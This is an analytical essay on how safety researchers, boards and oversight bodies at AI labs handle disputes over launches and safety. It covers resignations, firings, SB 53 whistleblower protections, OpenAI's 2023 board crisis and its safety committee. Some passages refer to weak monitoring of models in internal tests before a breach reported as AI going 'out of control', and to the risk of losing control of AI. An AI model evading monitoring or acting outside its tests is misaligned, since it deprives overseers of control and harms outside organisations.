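A safety researcher who loses an argument over computing power or a launch date can keep arguing, fall silent or quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and complaining from inside it "voice." The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more to someone they could lose. But exit can also remove the best critics. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, and few of those who remained pressed the railway to improve.

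Experienced AI researchers can leave easily because rival labs are eager to hire them. If the people most worried about safety leave first, a lab loses the employees most likely to object to its next launch.

Hirschman also saw that an organization can still harm people after they leave it. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school still live among poorly educated neighbors. Likewise, a researcher who expects a lab to build something dangerous is no safer after quitting. This gives researchers a reason to stay and argue for a long time, and to keep arguing in public after they leave.

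### Why an objection can cost more than a project

French-Owen's colleagues at OpenAI could start a project without asking permission. If it failed, they had mostly wasted their own time. An employee who asks for two more weeks of testing, however, is asking everyone else to wait to launch. So a manager can sincerely encourage initiative and still resent an employee who uses it to slow the team down.

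A self-interested employee would raise an objection when:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the objection changes the decision, V is how much the employee values that change, and c is the personal harm from speaking up, such as lost goodwill, a smaller bonus or dismissal. If V is 100, p is 5% and c is 8, the expected gain of 5 is less than c, so the employee keeps quiet. The employee would speak up if c fell to 4 or p doubled to 10%. Protection against retaliation lowers c, but p depends on whether managers ever change their plans in response to a warning.

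Employees can raise p by acting together. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, and OpenAI could not have replaced them. Altman returned within days. The letter is imperfect evidence of what they believed, because many signatories stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, and at least one later had second thoughts. A safety team of 25 people has far less power, since OpenAI can launch a product without that team.

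### Warnings that reached executives

The best evidence that raising concerns internally failed at OpenAI comes from two employees who emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and published its account in September 2026. Business Standard ran a shortened version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

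The employees got an answer, so their warning was not quite ignored. The case is more troubling because executives knew about a gap in monitoring and put the schedule first. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy helps explain why the people responding to OpenAI's July outage did not know what colleagues had seen, but it does not explain this exchange. A better procedure for passing warnings upward would not have helped these two employees, because their warning had already reached the executives.

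Unlike many insider accounts, the emails were also written without hindsight, because their writers did not yet know about the breach. They are weaker evidence of what the executives should have done. A large company receives many warnings, most of which do not come true, and the published account does not establish whether the tests that worried the two employees were the ones that later went wrong.

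According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted at once when outside researchers reported flaws. He also admitted that OpenAI needed to improve faster. Independent researchers disputed part of this, telling the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their bug reports, including one about a bug that exposed employees' internal communications.

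Other employees had been warning about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026).

Much of their concern was about OpenAI keeping most of its code in one shared repository, a habit that suits small, independent teams. Anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This helps engineers build on each other's work much faster, but it would also help a spy. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one did not contain its models' weights.

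Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. In his view, competition matters more than founding culture, and a cautious chief executive would face the same pressure. But in August 2026, after OpenAI decided the danger was serious, senior product executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The company could evidently spare them, though perhaps only by delaying other work.

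### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had seen leaders refuse his requests for computing power, so he knew firsthand how OpenAI divided its resources. On leaving, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The law and security publication Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint supports a narrower conclusion, that safety was losing the competition for resources.

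Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do." Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers. The move is some reason to be cautious about his criticism, but a researcher who had concluded that another lab would give safety work more support would also have moved.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, where he could see how the company was preparing for AGI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly when AGI arrived. He later told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks. His main fear was about how OpenAI would act in the future, so nobody could confirm it from what the company had done so far.

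Kokotajlo's departure also revealed why so few former employees had spoken. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' vested equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back that equity. Some bore Altman's signature, though this does not prove that he read them closely. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. It released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo kept his stock.

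In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

These terms make earlier departures hard to interpret. Some people who left a lab quietly before 2024 may have been satisfied with its safety work, while others may have been protecting their savings, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. There were therefore probably more critics in those years than spoke up.

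In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking labs to drop such terms and create an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

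### David Robinson's essay

Few public critics of OpenAI have worked on as many of its launches as David Robinson. He led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, which required collecting evidence from many teams against a deadline. In October 2026, after three and a half years, he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough," according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

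Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, a method that "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI agrees that it learns from failures, but it disagrees with Robinson about whether they will stay small enough to learn from. The flattering GPT-4o update supports OpenAI's view, since the company withdrew it within days of release. The Hugging Face breach supports Robinson's, because other organizations bore much of the harm before OpenAI understood what had happened.

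He called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices," but thought OpenAI was taking too little care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted labs to adopt the layered precautions of nuclear plants and airports, and wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of running such systems safely. This is one of his more useful observations because hiring criteria are part of a founding culture. However, he may not have met every colleague with that experience, and OpenAI could easily rebut the point by naming some.

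Robinson also said he had not stayed to fight for changes because he and his colleagues were so busy that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes." In Hirschman's account, employees choose between speaking up and leaving, but speaking up takes time. An organization that never punishes critics can still get little criticism if its staff are too busy.

Pusateri replied that OpenAI keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared, which supports his claim but does not address Robinson's complaint that staff had too little time to redesign how the company works.

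Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, joked that he had already made enough money from AI to say what he liked. Money may help explain why he was able to speak, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI rushes its launches.

### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so a safety resignation there is more surprising. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, quit with a public letter saying the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. *The Safety Exodus* reports that he wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions. Sharma was in a good position to see how Anthropic protects its models against misuse. But such general remarks do not identify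 a decision he thought was wrong, so they are weak evidence of any particular failure.

That same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policies at OpenAI, resigned over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. News stories grouped the two departures together, but someone could share Hitzig's worry about advertising and still think OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities were excellent. Counting both as safety resignations increases the total but makes it less informative.

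Jacob Coxon's departure had more effect. He had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that the companies were "gambling with our lives." He could compare the two labs from experience, and because he criticized both, he avoided suspicion of helping one against the other. However, having worked at the labs does not make his forecast that AI could cause human extinction reliable.

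A few days after Coxon's resignation became public, Dario Amodei presented a plan for developing AI more cautiously, and Altman backed it. Amodei may already have been working on the plan, but this is the closest example of an employee gaining more influence by leaving than by staying, if only because the resignation drew so much attention from outside the company.

### What people who stay have said

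Some employees criticize their lab and keep their jobs. Current OpenAI staff told WIRED about their concerns in August 2026, and Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, called for a change in its culture. Their criticism deserves particular attention because they can see the procedures now in use, while former employees' knowledge quickly goes out of date. It also shows that OpenAI tolerates some public criticism, at least from someone as senior as Barak.

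An Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that he often wonders if "maybe we should just stop," as quoted by Tech Brew (2026), but he stayed. Someone may stay at a lab in the hope of making a dangerous technology a little safer, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for existing. Staying therefore does not prove that an employee thinks the lab is careful enough.

Other insiders have disagreed with the critics more directly, including French-Owen, who had already left, and the preparedness team member who defended GPT-4o's week of testing. Neither account contradicts Leike, because a lab can employ many people on safety and still refuse one team the chips it needs.

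### The three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their letter about colleagues' fear of speaking up followed a week later. Because they were fired, their case is evidence about how OpenAI treats employees, not about why employees resign.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, OpenAI praised the researchers' work and denied retaliation, saying, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers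 Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

The three researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking details of OpenAI's newest models to The Information.

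Their public statements may have given OpenAI a motive to retaliate. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before the firings, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). But many safety researchers at OpenAI post about safety, and the company did not fire most of them. OpenAI also had good reason to take information security seriously. Later in October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

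Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that no one could judge whether dismissal was justified until OpenAI revealed what kind of information was involved, though he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. No outside body appears to have examined the evidence.

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, a fast-moving company that tightens its rules can easily have the problem the letter describes. Somebody who still works the old way can commit a serious breach without noticing that anything has changed. OpenAI had long let employees act first and settle the details later. The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time," and Korbak believed he was following the norms.

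Other employees have no more access to the investigation than outsiders do, so the effect on them depends on what they believe. A researcher who thinks careful contact with METR can get them fired will probably make less contact, whatever the real reason for Korbak's dismissal. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what staff may share with an evaluator and who can approve it. The examples would also help researchers who don't know what they may share.

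### How much weight the departures can bear

People who leave and speak publicly are likely to be more worried, richer or more confident of finding other work than colleagues with similar doubts, so they are not a random sample of staff. Those who stay also have reasons to be discreet. They may hold stock whose value depends on the company's reputation, and OpenAI spent much of 2026 preparing for a public listing. Former employees often keep their stock too. Because a public warning can cost them money, greed is a poor general explanation for their criticism.

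Kokotajlo's estimate from August 2024 implies that about 14 of some 30 people working on AGI safety had left OpenAI. Obsolete's account puts the loss slightly higher, at more than half. At the 13% annual turnover of the Stanford start-ups, a group of 30 would lose only about four people in one year and seven in two. The difference is hard to interpret, because AI researchers in the 2020s receive far better offers than the typical employee of a 1990s start-up did, and OpenAI has not published how many of its other researchers left over the same period.

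If 45% of capabilities researchers had also left, the safety departures would suggest that the company has trouble keeping staff in general. They would be strong evidence of a problem specific to safety if only 10% of capabilities researchers had left. None of the accounts includes the departure rate for that group. Labs could publish departure rates by type of work without naming anyone.

The similar complaints from people in very different jobs are more informative. Leike was asking for chips, Robinson was compiling reports, and the two employees who wrote to executives were worried about tests. All of them found that the launch schedule or the next product came first. Their accounts were not entirely independent, since Robinson had surely read what Leike wrote, but the two employees' emails recorded a reply from management. Together, the accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI often put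 speed ahead of safety between 2024 and mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about how often safety staff got their way, because a researcher who gets a launch delayed has little reason to resign or call a reporter.

### California's whistleblower law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It addresses part of the gap that the 2024 open letter described by protecting employees who report certain dangers, even if the lab has broken no law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report violations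 of SB 53 itself.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A lab may not punish them for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

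The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives chose recipients the law covers, although a court might ask whether poor monitoring was a catastrophic danger and whether their jobs qualified for protection. Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not count, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. It doesn't include newspapers or magazines either. Safety researchers who work closely with outside experts may therefore have the least protection when they talk to those experts, which is also where the rules are least clear.

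SB 53 also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors of such reports at least quarterly. That could make a warning more likely to change something, because a director might disagree with the executive who first rejected it. But a lab may release two models between quarterly reports, and directors who hear a warning can still decide to keep to the schedule.

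No use of these protections appears to have become public by early December 2026. ABC News and Bot Mutiny reported no SB 53 claim by the three dismissed researchers. Employees may have written confidentially to the attorney general. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized annual summaries of employees' reports.

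## Boards, founders and the last word on safety

Directors are the only people inside a company who can overrule its chief executive, but they often know little about its daily work. Most are part-time, and they read papers that managers have written, question managers at meetings, and approve budgets and senior appointments. A lab's directors can easily find out whether it has a safety framework and who runs it, but they will not normally see a tester's request for another week to test, or an alert that the on-call staff looked at and closed.

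Outside auditors check a company's accounts and report to its directors, which gives the directors a partial safeguard against a chief executive who misstates revenue. OpenAI's directors had no equivalent for safety in 2023, and most of what they knew about a model's tests came from the managers who wanted to launch it.

### Why dismissal is a poor way to stop a launch

A board's strongest power is to replace the chief executive. Suppose that delaying a launch would do a lab 2 units of harm, while dismissing its chief executive would do 100 through departures, lost contracts and confusion. A launch with an expected harm of 10 is well worth delaying. But if the directors' only power is dismissal, using it would do more harm than letting the launch go ahead. The same is true whenever the expected harm is between 2 and 100, and a chief executive who understands this can win every such dispute.

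Firing the chief executive may not stop a launch, since the successor can release the same model. A single bad decision rarely proves that someone is unfit to lead, so directors tend to collect evidence of a pattern. That can take a year, and by then the launches that worried them are long past.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, not to investors. By November the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside.

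Several of these people have since testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account warrants more caution than Toner's.

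Some of OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT, the most important launch in the company's history, after the public did, because managers had decided what was worth mentioning to the board. The omission may have been innocent. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone there expected it to become a huge success. In such an informal company, staff may not have thought that a preview needed the board's attention.

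The directors' complaint about safety reviews was more serious. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati confirmed in sworn testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the joint safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes McCauley as saying the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received. She also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. If so, replacing Altman alone might not have been enough to fix the culture.

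Even a perfectly honest chief executive would have passed on rough results, so better information would have helped only up to a point. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. In her view, the joint safety board's methods became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The dismissal and the revolt

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. By his own account, he was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in 2023. The outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

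The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the center of that episode, or to several other people the memo named, and when asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He did not recall any director discussing whether to interview them.

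This weakens the board's case considerably. The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what others told them about the company, yet they acted on a document whose author had not checked its claim about a safety review. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

On November 17, 2023, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," as quoted by The Verge (2026). The announcement gave no examples, so employees could not assess the accusation against a leader they knew. Sutskever had not expected them "to feel strongly either way," but nearly all of them signed the letter demanding Altman's return, including Sutskever himself and Murati, who had supplied his evidence. Altman returned within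 five days.

During those days, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her position was formally defensible, because the nonprofit existed to benefit the public, not to preserve a company. But the staff could have done much the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them, so ending OpenAI probably would not have slowed the technology much.

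The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed it and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. A merger would have put people known for taking safety seriously in charge, but it would also have handed OpenAI to a competitor, which gave employees a reason to distrust the directors' judgment.

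### The review and the defense of Altman

After Altman's return, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

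That finding is compatible with the directors' testimony, though the two seem to conflict. The directors dismissed Altman because they thought they could not oversee safety if they could not believe him, not because they wanted to stop a dangerous product. OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale treated the disputed safety reviews. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but was too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it.

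Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI since 2017, publicly defended Altman a week after the dismissal. He had once strongly opposed selling AI products. In 2020 he told Altman, in front of colleagues, that releasing something was a terrible idea, and Altman responded by asking for his advice. Achiam had since come to believe that public releases taught the company a great deal about safety and let the rest of the world help decide which risks were acceptable. He had waited for the board to explain itself before signing the letter, and he thought it had made no case at all.

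Achiam disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI. By the time he testified in 2026, he had sold more than $10 million of its shares and still held millions of dollars' worth (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His evidence is still useful because it is firsthand and concerns safety directly. He attributed some of the conflict to Altman's ability to describe another person's position so well that the person mistakes his understanding for a promise. This might account for some of the contradictory assurances that Sutskever called lying, but not for a false statement about what a lawyer had said.

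Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who left. Under questioning, she also said OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. The jury ruled on Musk's claims, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI had told its directors enough. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, addressed that question. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a required safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove such a release had happened.

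### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI now has a less drastic way to stop a launch than dismissing its chief executive. It created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management and named a new chair, Zico Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. The Decoder listed D'Angelo, a retired general and a former Sony executive as the other members. In the earlier example, directors with the power to delay one release could act once the expected harm passed 2 rather than 100.

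In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and the committee remained part of its board. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he has "full observation rights" at its meetings, as Fortune (2025) reported.

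Under the agreements, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is a strong rule if it covers the right decisions. A 2025 analysis by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reported that the rule covers everything the committee's members do and decide. OpenAI has not explained how far it extends beyond the committee. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident were complaining about a testing schedule, and executives usually settle such schedules without asking a director.

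The same people sit on both boards, except for the members who sit only on the foundation's. The foundation's stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, so it also gains when OpenAI's products do well. In a September 2026 audit of the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that two directors appointed that summer run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. All of this makes the rule harder to follow, though it doesn't prove that any director has put money first.

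Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence of what the committee has done. He said it had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answer had delayed the model. He said he had met no pushback. The informal delays may matter more, because a team that expects Kolter's questions has a reason to run the tests before he asks. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what changed in the meantime.

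His testimony came before the summer's incidents at OpenAI. The committee's best-known power, halting releases, was little use against the Hugging Face breach because the models were in an internal test. Its responsibilities also include development practices, so it could have asked how staff monitored such tests. Nobody has said whether it did, or whether anyone told it about the warnings in May and June. After the breach, it oversaw the company's review, and OpenAI (2026) said the company was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. In September, OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the incidents.

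*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. According to Kolter, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. A few part-time directors cannot follow that much work, so they depend on summaries from managers, as their predecessors did in 2023. The committee could hire a small staff of its own with access to incident logs and test results. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." If other directors share his view, they may see little need for such a staff.

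The foundation did add expertise in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which should satisfy a requirement for a second director who serves the foundation alone. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says this on joining is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without asking questions. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify, but the committee has produced few of those so far.

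A month later, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter about the firings to the committee and two other advisory bodies. They wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members as well as senior executives. They also mentioned rumors about a "board-level memo" that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly. Directors need employees who will talk to them directly, because managers may leave out bad news. If staff believe such conversations put their jobs at risk, the committee will learn less, whatever the true reason for the firings.

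The committee can slow a launch, and Kolter's testimony is good evidence that it has. There is much less evidence that it has changed how OpenAI's teams work between launches.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders worried instead that a parent company would push their research toward its own commercial ends. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board for DeepMind's technology but never published a list of members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly modeled on those of nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the kind of AI they hoped to build.

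The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that Demis Hassabis had told DeepMind's staff the month before. A group of mostly senior Google executives would review the lab's work for ethical problems.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Few other owners could have paid for its research, and Google had good reason not to finance a lab it could not direct. The legal independence DeepMind wanted might not have helped it. OpenAI's nonprofit had that independence, and its directors still had to give way when the staff and Microsoft turned against them.

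DeepMind's failed plan for an outside board was also meant to protect the founders from Google, and might not have protected anyone from the founders' own mistakes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind's founders had obtained a similar assurance when they sold the company, but one of them, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post defending the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. An outside board might have objected or agreed with him. Without one, the decision stayed with executives who answered to Google.

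There is no record of an independent body correcting DeepMind's culture, because none ever had the power to do so. Google's internal councils may have changed particular projects, but they do not publish their decisions.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic's founders designed a check on their own power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. The trust gained the right to choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. Christiano was one of its first five trustees, until he left for a government job. Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, shows how the trust's power relates to the founders' power.

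According to Fortune's account of the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The vote lapses only if the holding company has fewer than three of the co-founders for 90 days.

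There is a good safety argument for giving founders this much control. Shareholders who want faster growth cannot vote them out for delaying a model, and founders who give away most of their wealth have less to gain from a rushed launch. With this control, a founder who cares about safety can protect a careful culture for many years. The same arrangement would protect a founder who had become careless, or who was sincerely wrong about a risk, and then only the trust's directors could do much about it.

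On paper, those directors are in a stronger position than OpenAI's were in 2023. The trustees who choose them own no shares, and a majority of the board can replace the chief executive. But in practice they would face much the same difficulty. If they dismissed Dario Amodei over a launch, many employees would probably take his side, and the six other founders would still have their vote. The trust's powers have no end date, but the filing allows amendments, so the trust's security depends on who must agree to them.

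The public record of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists mainly of appointments to the company's board. The trust chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have experience running large technology businesses, but neither was known for work on AI safety. There is no known case of the trust or the directors it chose overruling the founders on a safety question.

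The trust had a chance to do so in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Under the policy then in force, the board had to approve such a change after consulting the trust. The trustees may have agreed that the old promise was unworkable, or they may have argued against the change in private and lost. They haven't publicly indicated which, although this was probably the most important change to Anthropic's safety rules since the company wrote them.

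## Whether fast, decentralized organizations can be safe

Boards, release gates and central reviewers take decisions away from the team that builds a system. Research on ordinary software companies suggests that this can slow development without making the product more reliable. If AI models were like ordinary software, a lab might be able to keep the small, fast teams of its founding culture and still be safe, by giving them better tests and quicker ways to undo mistakes.

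### What DORA found about speed and stability

Much of the evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which has spent more than a decade studying how organizations build and release software. In DevOps, the people who write software also help keep it running, which is close to local ownership. Google acquired DORA in 2018, according to RedMonk (2025).

In its annual survey, DORA put about 150 questions to people at thousands of organizations, according to Coelho (2026) in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. Two of the survey's four main measures cover speed (how often a team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users), and the other two cover stability (the share of changes that cause a failure and how long the team takes to restore service). People reported these figures for their own work, and the researchers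 grouped respondents with similar answers.

DORA usually found that the fastest teams were also the most stable, though many managers had assumed that going faster meant giving up some stability. In its 2019 report, the "elite" group released changes 208 times as often as the slowest group, and its changes were one-seventh as likely to fail.

Small changes probably explain much of this. DORA advises teams to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and recover from. An engineer who has just released ten lines of code knows where to look when something breaks.

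The link between speed and stability is less clear than it first appeared. DX's *History of DORA* recounts that in 2019 the failure rate did not combine cleanly with the other measures into a single measure of performance. In 2022 the researchers could no longer find an elite group. The surveys also can't prove that speed causes stability, since excellent engineers may produce both.

DORA's finding on outside approval is the most awkward one for supporters of release gates. *Streamlining change approval* found that "heavyweight" approval, in which a senior manager or a committee outside the team must agree to a change, hurt delivery performance. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three of the DORA researchers, reported that teams with outside approval were slower and took longer to restore service, and that their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book called such approval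 "worse than having no change approval process at all," as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

One likely reason is that committee approval groups changes into larger batches. Suppose a team finishes three changes a day and a committee meets every ten working days. Each meeting will cover 30 changes, and if the service fails after they are released together, the engineers will have 30 possible causes to investigate. The committee also knows the code less well than the people who wrote it. DORA still favors review, but by a colleague during development, with automated tests to catch what the author and reviewer miss. This can satisfy rules against approving one's own work.

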